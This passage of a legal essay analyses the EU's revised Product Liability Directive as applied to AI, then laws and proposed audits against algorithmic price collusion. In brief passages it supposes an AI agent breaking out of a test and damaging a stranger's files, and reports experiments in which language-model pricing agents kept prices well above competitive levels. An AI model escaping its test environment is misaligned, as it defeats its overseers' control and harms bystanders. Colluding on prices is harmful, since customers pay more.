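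Liability is strict, so the maker's care is irrelevant. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Unlike most American claimants in a design case, the injured person does not have to show that the maker should have foreseen the harm. The directive's recitals, which explain its rules, also cover learning systems. A maker that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, according to the text that the Council of the EU published before the signing.

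The recitals also treat a machine user's lapse of concentration as foreseeable, and another person's mistake does not reduce what the maker owes the victim. Under these rules, on the facts of *Benavides*, Tesla would have owed the victims all their compensation instead of 33 per cent, and could then have sought a contribution from the driver.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use for work. It therefore doesn't cover a customer who overpaid or an investor misled by a trading program.

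### Disclosure and the presumptions

Most European countries have no equivalent of American discovery, so a victim may never see the maker's test results. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the maker to disclose its evidence. The order may cover only what is necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who attends a hearing. The maker may have to compile new documents from its records and present technical material in a form the claimant can understand. The maker can also request evidence from the claimant.

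The association of German chambers of commerce (DIHK) objected to Germany's draft product liability law in its *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025). It argued that the disclosure rules contradict basic principles of German civil procedure and would force companies to produce elaborate documentation to protect themselves against speculative requests. The burden on companies is real, but the claimant first has to show a plausible case, and without disclosure many elements that are difficult but possible to prove would stay unproved.

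Article 10 keeps the burden of proof on the claimant but adds five presumptions:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence when it had to | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | The product was defective |
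| The product was defective, and the damage is of a kind that typically goes with that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A robot whose battery catches fire would probably qualify too. A chatbot that fluently gives a child dangerous advice probably would not, because it appears to be working normally. Most claims about an AI system's decisions will therefore need the presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult.

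Courts decide case by case whether the difficulties are excessive. The recitals list machine learning as one reason they might be, and another is a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining how an AI system works. Claimants must argue that they face such difficulties, but they don't have to prove it or explain how the system works. This is sensible because a claimant who could explain the system would have little need for the presumption.

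The claimant must also show that the defect or the causal link is *likely*, a term the directive does not define. The recitals contrast it with the usual national standard of proof, which often requires a high degree of probability. A German judge, for instance, must normally be convinced that a fact is true. Civil claimants in the United States already face a lower standard, so this presumption would change little there.

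According to the recitals, the lower standard avoids reversing the burden of proof. Jones Day, a law firm that advises companies, reports in *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* that Sweden nevertheless interprets the presumptions as a reversal in practice. The firm warns that makers of complex products will have to prove their products safe before the claimant has proved a defect. That overstates the change, because a claimant with no evidence of a likely defect still loses. The warning is closer to the truth for a maker who has kept no records and so has nothing with which to rebut the presumption.

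### One fire, with and without the presumptions

Suppose Marta, who lives in Cologne, buys a new kitchen robot in January 2027. In May a fire burns her hands and ruins her kitchen, at a cost of €60,000. Investigators find a charred cloth on a hot ring of the hob. The robot had just wiped the hob, but Marta's teenage son had also been cooking. The maker has since replaced the robot's AI model and kept no copy of the old one.

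Marta's expert tests the current model, reads other owners' complaints online and estimates that the old model left a cloth on a hot ring 3 times in 10,000 evenings. The expert assumes that a teenager does so 2 times in 10,000. Since one of them left the cloth there, the chance that the robot did it is 3 ÷ (3 + 2), or 60 per cent.

Without the presumptions, Marta probably loses. A 60 per cent chance will not convince a German judge that the robot caused the fire, and nobody can test the old model to prove that it was defective. With them, the case could go as follows:

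1. Marta gives the court the fire report, the robot's job history and the complaints. The judge finds her claim plausible and orders the maker to disclose its test reports, its own complaint file and any copy of the old model.
2. If the maker refuses, the judge presumes a defect. In this case it complies, and since it can't disclose a model that it no longer has, this presumption does not apply.
3. The test reports show 1,000 trials without a cloth on a ring. The complaint file contains dozens of incidents like Marta's.
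4. Marta argues that proof is excessively difficult because the robot relies on machine learning and the old model is gone. The complaints make a defect likely, and the 60 per cent estimate makes it likely that the defect caused the fire. The judge presumes both.
5. The maker tries to rebut the presumptions with its 1,000 clean trials. They prove little, because a test that short would usually miss so rare a mistake. A video of the son dropping the cloth would have won the case.
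6. The maker pleads that it could not have known about the defect. The judge rejects this defence and awards Marta €60,000, but not the price of the robot.

The defence in the last step is the *development-risk defence*. Under Article 11, a maker escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The recitals set the standard at the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the maker knew. The maker in Marta's case cannot use the defence, because anyone could have found the problem by running enough trials.

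Makers can usually also argue in their defence that the defect arose after the sale, but not if it was caused by software they still control or by a missing safety update.

The presumptions do not settle how safe a kitchen robot must be. The maker of Marta's robot could argue that it was hardly more careless than a teenager, while Marta would reply that people expect a machine never to leave a cloth on a hot ring. The judge has to choose between these arguments, however good the records are.

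Presumptions also produce mistakes. In 100 fires like Marta's, the robot would have caused about 60. Under the ordinary German standard the maker pays for none of them, and with the presumptions it pays for all 100. Making it pay 60 per cent of each claim, by analogy with *Sindell*, would produce the right total, but the directive has no such rule. Making the maker pay for 40 fires the robot didn't cause is arguably better than leaving 60 victims without compensation, particularly as the maker could have reduced the uncertainty by keeping the old model.

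Keeping the model would have helped the maker if the robot was safe, since 10,000 clean trials would have been strong evidence against a defect. If the robot was dangerous, running the trials would have given Marta nearly conclusive proof. A maker that suspects a fault may therefore still be tempted to delete the model, though it gains less by doing so now that the victim needs to show only that a defect was likely.

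### National laws

All 27 member states must pass national laws to put the directive into effect by 9 December 2026. In June only Hungary had done so, and ten others had published drafts, according to Jones Day. By September three states had passed their laws and twelve more had drafts, according to the Drug and Device Law Blog (2026). Germany's parliament passed its law in October, bringing the total to at least four. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, calls the German law the first comprehensive reform of the country's product liability rules since 1989. In Austria, Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, found on 4 December that consultation on a ministry draft had ended but no government bill had reached parliament.

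Delay matters because people generally can't sue a company under a directive until their country has turned it into law. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite that law.

The national laws will also differ, although the directive mostly forbids states from being stricter or more lenient. Under Sweden's draft, a claimant must go through disclosure before relying on excessive difficulty, while under Finland's a prior request helps but is optional. States may abolish the development-risk defence within limits. Finland's draft omits it, while Germany and Sweden proposed to keep it. Someone injured by an AI system in a way that no one could have discovered beforehand could therefore win in Finland and lose in Germany.

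### A delayed law and a withdrawn one

The presumption for breaking a safety rule may be the most useful one for AI, because the recitals apply it to a product that lacks legally required logging equipment. A missing log would then help the victim instead of the maker. The EU's AI Act will require automatic logging in systems it classes as high-risk, but lawmakers have postponed this requirement. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that it will start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

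Suppose that in spring 2027 a hospital buys a program that ranks emergency patients by urgency, a use the AI Act classes as high-risk. The program puts a man with a heart attack at the back of the queue, and because it kept no logs, nobody can tell how it weighed his symptoms. He can't rely on the AI Act's logging duty, which does not yet apply. It may never apply to this program, since the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duty starts, unless their design later changes significantly. He can still argue that the program broke other safety rules, such as those for medical devices, or that proof is excessively difficult.

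The EU has also abandoned a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022. It would have eased claims against anyone who used an AI system carelessly, including claims for losses that the Product Liability Directive does not cover. If a claimant proved the carelessness, and it was reasonably likely to have influenced what the system did, the court would have presumed that the carelessness caused the result. For systems that were not high-risk, this would have applied only if causation was excessively difficult to prove.

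The proposal could have helped Nadia, whose bank's AI agent seemed to mark her down for her postcode. She can't use the Product Liability Directive, because a refused loan is not damage to her health, property or data. In the weaker version of her case, she could not show that her postcode probably made the difference, but she might have shown that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the result. She would first have had to prove that the bank was at fault, which for a high-risk use such as credit scoring mostly meant proving a breach of AI Act duties. The postponement would therefore have weakened this presumption too.

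The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October 2026 for new AI liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. But Kokalari led Parliament's work on the amendment that delayed part of that Act, so the Act does not yet help victims much.

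Some of the pressure for a new law comes from harm that AI agents cause during testing. Jahangir (2026) discusses this harm with Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Under the Product Liability Directive, a developer can escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. A developer could try that defence if its agent broke out of a test and damaged a stranger's files.

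### Presuming something that never happened

In *Summers*, one of the hunters had fired the pellet, and in *Sindell*, some company had made the pills. The court did not know which one, so it used a presumption to decide who would bear the loss. When a required element is absent, there is no such uncertainty for a presumption to address.

Suppose a law told courts to presume an agreement whenever rival shops keep the same high price for six months. The two owners whose managers exchanged eleven messages and then died would lose, because nobody can prove what the messages contained. That would be fair if the law had also required the owners to keep such messages. The owners of the two learning programs, however, could rebut the presumption with their logs.

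The presumption would be hardest on people who had done nothing unlawful. A petrol station owner on Martha's Vineyard who sets prices by reading the sign across the road would have trouble disproving an agreement, because the owner has no record of not making one. A shop with a fully logged pricing program could disprove one easily.

A presumption of intent to spoof fails in the same way. A court might presume that a trader who cancels 296 of 300 large orders had planned to cancel them. That would be reasonable if the trader placed the orders by hand, and it would save investors from having to find an incriminating email. But a firm whose program learned the pattern could rebut the presumption by producing its instructions to the program and testifying truthfully that nobody had planned the cancellations. The presumption from copyright registration would likewise have failed once Thaler admitted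 that his machine had made the picture.

Lawmakers can prevent this by making the presumption *conclusive*, which means the defendant may not rebut it. In *Michael H. v. Gerald D.* (1989), blood tests showed a 98.07 per cent probability that Michael was a girl's father. But her mother was married to Gerald and lived with him, and California conclusively presumed that a child born to such a couple was the husband's. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law. Justice Antonin Scalia explained in the leading opinion that the law, though written as a presumption, expressed a policy of protecting the family from paternity claims like Michael's.

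A conclusive presumption of agreement would likewise be a rule against keeping identical high prices, though it would be called a rule against agreements. Ayres and Balkin's presumption that programs intend the foreseeable consequences of what they do also has to be conclusive, because an owner could otherwise defeat it by proving that the program intended nothing. Their policy may well be right, but a rule that keeps the old name also keeps the old penalties. Price-fixing can lead to prison because Congress had in mind people who secretly agree to cheat their customers, which the kettle sellers did not do.

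In American criminal cases, the Constitution rules out this kind of presumption. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), a man charged with deliberate homicide admitted the killing but denied that he had acted purposely or knowingly. The judge told the jury that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts. The Supreme Court unanimously held this unconstitutional, because the jury could have taken it to relieve the prosecution of proving intent. So a prosecutor could not use such a presumption to convict the owner of a program that had learned to spoof on its own.

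## Replacing the element with a rule on conduct or effects

Lawmakers who want to stop a practice can forbid it directly, without presuming an agreement or intent that never existed. The kind of rule then determines what the claimant has to prove. A rule on design or inputs forbids a feature of the program, as the RealPage settlement does by barring recent rental data. A duty of care requires people to take reasonable precautions when they choose and run a program. An effects test depends on what happened in the market or was likely to happen, as the EU's ban on misleading trading signals does.

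Any of these rules could in principle apply to the kettle sellers, because none of them depends on whether the owners agreed. They can also apply to people whom the old rule rightly excluded.

### California keeps the agreement

California's Assembly Bill 325 amended the Cartwright Act, the state's main competition law, from 1 January 2026. A letter to petrol sellers from the state's Division of Petroleum Market Oversight, *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025), sets out the new wording. The Act now defines a *common pricing algorithm* as any method, computerised or not, that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data to suggest, set or otherwise affect prices or other terms of sale. The data need not be confidential, so the free price-copying tools that online marketplaces offer their sellers would probably qualify.

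The main prohibition applies only to using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a "contract, combination in the form of a trust ...", so the claimant must still prove an agreement. If both kettle sellers had bought the same program, they would have a common pricing algorithm but no agreement.

Another provision does drop the agreement requirement. It prohibits anyone who uses or distributes a common pricing algorithm from coercing someone else into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. Suppose a vendor cancels the subscription of any hotel that rejects more than a tenth of its recommendations. A guest could prove this from the contracts and emails, without showing what the hotels knew about one another. Courts will have to decide whether milder pressure, such as repeated reminders from an account manager, also counts as coercion.

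The law also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. A complaint need only make an agreement plausible, and does not have to include facts "tending to exclude the possibility of independent action." Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms* calls this more forgiving than the standard for conspiracy claims under the Sherman Act. Claimants whose evidence is in a vendor's files are therefore more likely to reach discovery, though they will still lose if the files show that nobody agreed.

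### The drivers' case against Kalibrate

On 22 June 2026 three drivers sued Kalibrate, which makes fuel-pricing software, and petrol retailers including Marathon, BP, Circle K and Walmart. ArentFox Schiff's *California's New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026) notes that the drivers relied only on California law, unlike earlier claimants in pricing-software cases. The retailers run more than 1,700 stations in the state, according to *Gas station owners have found a use case for AI, lawsuit says* (Rico, 2026).

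In *Joel Casciani, Paola Hartman, and Crystal Turnbough vs. Knowledge Support Systems, Inc*, the drivers' lawyer, Economides, alleges that the software connects directly to pumps and signs. Stations allegedly give it confidential cost and sales figures and let it make up to 90 per cent of their pricing decisions. A feature for "restorations" allegedly lets nearly all the stations in an area raise their prices sharply at about the same time. The complaint estimates the average overcharge at 6 cents a gallon, rising to as much as 30 cents where many stations use the software.

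The complaint bases those estimates on a study of German petrol stations, which can't show an agreement in California. The drivers' main claim requires an agreement, so they allege that each retailer adopted Kalibrate with "the shared understanding that their competitors were doing the same", the rim that courts looked for in the RealPage and casino-hotel cases. They also argue that each retailer's own contract with Kalibrate is unlawful. They wouldn't have to prove the rim under that theory, but courts usually judge such contracts under the rule of reason.

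On 1 July, *Gas giants use AI to raise prices, lawsuit says* (McGlinchy, 2026) described the case as a test of the state's antitrust law. No judge had yet ruled on the allegations. The drivers may not benefit from the new pleading standard because they sued in a federal court in Sacramento. Federal courts normally apply their own pleading rules, even to claims under state law.

### New York bans the tool

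New York's law, in force since 15 December 2025, goes further than California's but covers only rented homes. It bars landlords from setting rents or lease terms with algorithms that analyse current or past information from several landlords. Morrison Foerster notes that the ban applies whether or not the information is public. One offence depends on "reckless disregard", according to techyes, but simply using the software is a separate violation.

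A tenant can therefore prove a breach easily, using the landlord's software subscription and a description of what the software does. But the rule also prohibits harmless uses. Suppose a landlord with twelve flats has one standing empty at $3,400 a month, and a program that reads other landlords' public advertisements suggests $3,200. The rule forbids the landlord to follow that advice, although a neighbour who calculated the same rent by hand from the same advertisements could charge it.

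RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that it violates free speech and due process. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), the company calls the law the "Rent Advice Statute" and describes its business as giving advice about renting properties. May's *RealPage rent-setting ban challenge could erode antitrust laws, New York AG says* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Letitia James, replied that the challenge would undermine antitrust enforcement and loosen long-standing limits on commercial speech. In March 2026 James's office was still urging the court to dismiss the case (Law360's *RealPage, Inc. v. James*).

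Dropping the agreement element makes a law easier to challenge on free-speech grounds. Nobody has a constitutional right to fix prices with a rival, even though rivals fix prices by talking. If a law forbids a price recommendation without requiring proof of an agreement, the state can't rely on that rule and has to defend the law in some other way, for example as a regulation of commercial conduct.

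Unlike California's law, New York's could reach programs that learn separately. Suppose two landlords buy learning agents from different vendors, and each agent reads the other landlord's rents. California's definition covers only a methodology that two or more persons use, and its main ban would require an agreement in any case. New York's ban, as Morrison Foerster describes it, depends on what information the program analyses, so it would apply to both landlords even if they had never heard of each other. It would also apply to the kettle sellers if it were not limited to housing.

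It is less clear whether extending such a rule to other products would help. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, hiding the rival's prices was among the changes that lowered prices most. But Schwartz argues that a program without competitors' prices is much less useful to customers because it can't respond quickly to a competitor's price cut. Such a program might also infer those prices from other data, as medical-imaging systems inferred patients' race from scans.

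### A duty of care for copying tools

Schwartz would instead make it negligent to use a pricing program that is too *gullible*, meaning too ready to follow a competitor's price upwards. A shopkeeper matching prices by hand would have stopped long before the biology book on Amazon reached $23 million, so a seller who leaves the matching to a program creates a new risk. Schwartz compares that seller to a software company that leaves its product easy to hack, because an outsider can steer either program into harming other people.

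Under the narrowest version of the duty, a program is gullible if it reacts to competitors but never checks for *deadweight loss*, which here means sales lost because the price is too high, even though a lower price would still cover the cost. Suppose a kettle costs the shop £20 and a rival's price rises to £60. A program that moves to £59 and stays there is gullible, but it would not be if it sometimes tried £45, counted the extra sales and kept whichever price earned more. Schwartz thinks this test would be predictable and would catch nearly all the ready-made tools on Amazon and Walmart Marketplace.

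An expert could check most such programs by reading their rules. The duty would also apply to a shop that deliberately chose an easily manipulated tool to keep prices high, without anyone having to prove that intent.

Schwartz thinks the FTC's existing consumer protection powers don't extend this far, so Congress would have to create the duty. Only the FTC would enforce it, which would avoid a flood of private lawsuits. The agency could concentrate on the marketplaces that supply the tools instead of on thousands of small shops.

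One objection is that the duty would deter small sellers from using helpful software. Schwartz replies that marketplaces often earn money from each sale, so they have a reason to improve their tools instead of withdrawing them. Another objection is that sellers would turn to a few large suppliers, whose similar programs might coordinate more easily. The answer is that most small sellers probably use the marketplace's own tool already, and any competent supplier could meet such a low standard. Critics might also say that nobody can tell how gullible a trained program is, because it may notice lost sales in some situations but not others. Schwartz would therefore begin with programs that never check at all.

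That makes the rule workable, but it leaves out the programs that are hardest for competition law to handle. Schwartz assumes that a little more sophistication makes coordinated high prices much less likely, and that programs able to find such prices on their own don't yet exist. The language-model experiments count against both assumptions. The agents that Fish and colleagues tested tracked their own profits and still charged well above the competitive price. The kettle sellers' programs would satisfy the duty too, since they had tried lower prices and found that the cuts earned nothing. The duty is still worth having, because copying tools are common and the precaution is easy to take.

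### Auditing a seller's own prices

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test that those programs could fail. A regulator uses the prices and sales recorded by a seller's program to work out whether other prices would have earned noticeably more. Economists and computer scientists call the shortfall *regret*.

Suppose one of the kettle shops pays £20 for each kettle and charges £30 on quiet days and £40 on busy days. The table gives what it would have sold and earned in a day at each price if the other shop's price that day had stayed the same.

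| | At £30 | At £36 | At £40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 12 sold, £120 profit | 4 sold, £64 profit | 2 sold, £40 profit |
| Busy day | 18 sold, £180 profit | 15 sold, £240 profit | 10 sold, £200 profit |

On quiet days the shop chose the best price available. On busy days it earned £200 when it could have earned £240 by charging £36, so its regret was £40 on each busy day. If half the days were busy, its average regret was £20 a day.

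The reason not to charge £36 was that the other shop would soon have matched the cut. The audit deliberately ignores this by holding the other shop's prices at their actual levels, so a price that is profitable only because a cut would bring retaliation produces regret. In the simulated market used in most of the pricing experiments, two sellers who both charge the monopoly price each have a regret of about 0.07 a round, which is what either would have gained by undercutting the other.

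The audit would also catch the Gemini and Claude agents that kept prices high while rarely retaliating, which Sethi's test would miss.

Hartline and colleagues use *calibrated regret*, which considers each price separately:

regret = average over all rounds of (profit at the best replacement price − profit at the price charged)

The replacement price has to be the same every time the seller charged a given price. A simpler test compares the seller's total profit with what the best single price would have earned throughout. The kettle shop would pass it. The shop earned £320 over one quiet day and one busy day, while charging the same price on both days would have earned £300 at £30, £304 at £36 and £240 at £40. The shop gains enough from varying its price that the simpler test does not detect its high price on busy days.

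A real regulator wouldn't have the table, because nobody knows what the shop would have sold at prices it didn't charge. Hartline and colleagues therefore require the program to pick each price at random with known probabilities. If it offers £36 to one customer in twenty, each sale at £36 counts twenty times in the estimate of sales at that price. They prove that any good pricing program can meet this requirement at little cost by choosing a random price in a small share of rounds.

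The amount of data that is sure to be enough is

T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × P/ε)² × (1/π + 1)²

where *k* is the number of possible prices, *P* is the highest price, *ε* is the margin of error, *π* is the smallest probability with which the program picks any price, and *α* is the accepted risk of a wrong result. For three prices up to £40, each offered to at least 10 per cent of customers, a 5 per cent risk and a margin of £1 per customer, the formula gives about 20.5 million customers. A shop with 100 customers a day would need more than 500 years to collect that many. A website with 200,000 a day would need about three and a half months. Smaller samples may work in practice, but the method plainly suits large online sellers better than a street with two kettle shops.

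Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, dropped the requirement that a program have some chance of choosing every price, because a seller may reasonably never want to charge certain prices, such as £3.00 instead of £2.99. For a price with no data, the auditor now assumes the worst case for the seller that fits the sales data. If the kettle shop had never tried £36 on a busy day, the auditor would assume it could have sold 18 kettles at that price, the same number as at £30, since customers don't buy more at a higher price. The assumed profit is then £288 and the regret £88. By trying £36, the shop could show that it would have sold only 15, which reduces the regret to £40. The seller bears the burden of proof, and missing data counts against it.

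Under both the original and refined versions of the audit, a seller that fails has broken the rule, whatever it intended and however its prices affected the market. Hartline and colleagues therefore classify the audit as a per se rule. They defend this strictness by pointing out that a seller can pass whatever its rivals do, that good programs are readily available, and that a business seeking profit has little reason to use a bad one.

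In a 1988 case, the appeals judge Stephen Breyer called it "close to impossible" to devise an enforceable remedy for tacit collusion, and asked how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. The audit also answers this argument, because it amounts to such an order in a form that a program can follow and a regulator can check.

A seller's intent does not affect whether it passes the test. Hartline and colleagues imagine a seller that flips a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one. If the coin selects the competitive program, the seller passes, even if the regulator has evidence of the coin flip.

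The audit's main weakness is that the regulator may know the seller's costs only roughly. It must then use whichever plausible cost makes the seller look best. If a kettle might cost the shop anything from £20 to £28, the auditor would choose £27. At that cost, the shop's quiet-day price is still as good as any other, and on a busy day the shop earns £130 by charging £40, when £36 would have earned it £135. The regret falls from £40 to £5 for each busy day, which might be low enough to pass. Hartline, Wang and Zhang found the same problem in simulations, where programs given their true costs charged high prices that looked competitive for a seller with higher costs. They propose that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in each market, which brings back some of the inquiry that a per se rule is meant to avoid.

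The audit would cover the kettle sellers without treating them as having agreed. But it would also forbid a program from doing what a petrol station owner on Martha's Vineyard may lawfully do by hand, and it would penalise a shop whose program merely performed badly.

### What an effects test costs

American discrimination law has used an effects test, known as *disparate impact*, for more than fifty years. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a North Carolina power company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general aptitude tests for its better jobs. The requirements excluded Black workers far more often than white ones, and the company could not show that they measured the ability to do the work. The U.S. Supreme Court held them unlawful under Title VII, the federal employment discrimination law, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

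The test works well for opaque software because nobody has to find out why a program selected one group at a higher rate or whether anyone intended it to. Suppose an employer's AI program shortlists 60 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants. The women's selection rate is half the men's, well below the four-fifths that federal agencies use as a rule of thumb. The employer then has to show that the program is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if it does, the women can win by identifying an equally useful method that has a smaller disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

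The business-necessity defence protects many innocent employers, but they still have to pay for studies and lawyers to prove it, and some do harm by trying to avoid a lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. White and Hispanic firefighters who expected promotion sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4, holding that the city had discriminated by race because it threw out the results without strong evidence that the exam was unlawful. Similarly, a shop that feared failing a pricing audit might abandon a program that had been lowering its prices.

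An effects test is also politically vulnerable, because its opponents can point to people it burdens who meant no harm. On 23 April 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order's stated reason was that such liability pushes employers to take race into account to avoid lawsuits, and it directed agencies to make enforcement a low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

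The president could not repeal Title VII's test because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991, so workers can still sue. But a rejected applicant seldom has the employer's figures for everyone else who applied, and a federal agency is better placed to get them. If Congress repealed the test, the women the AI program rejected would have to prove that someone meant to exclude them, and the employer's complete records would show that nobody did.
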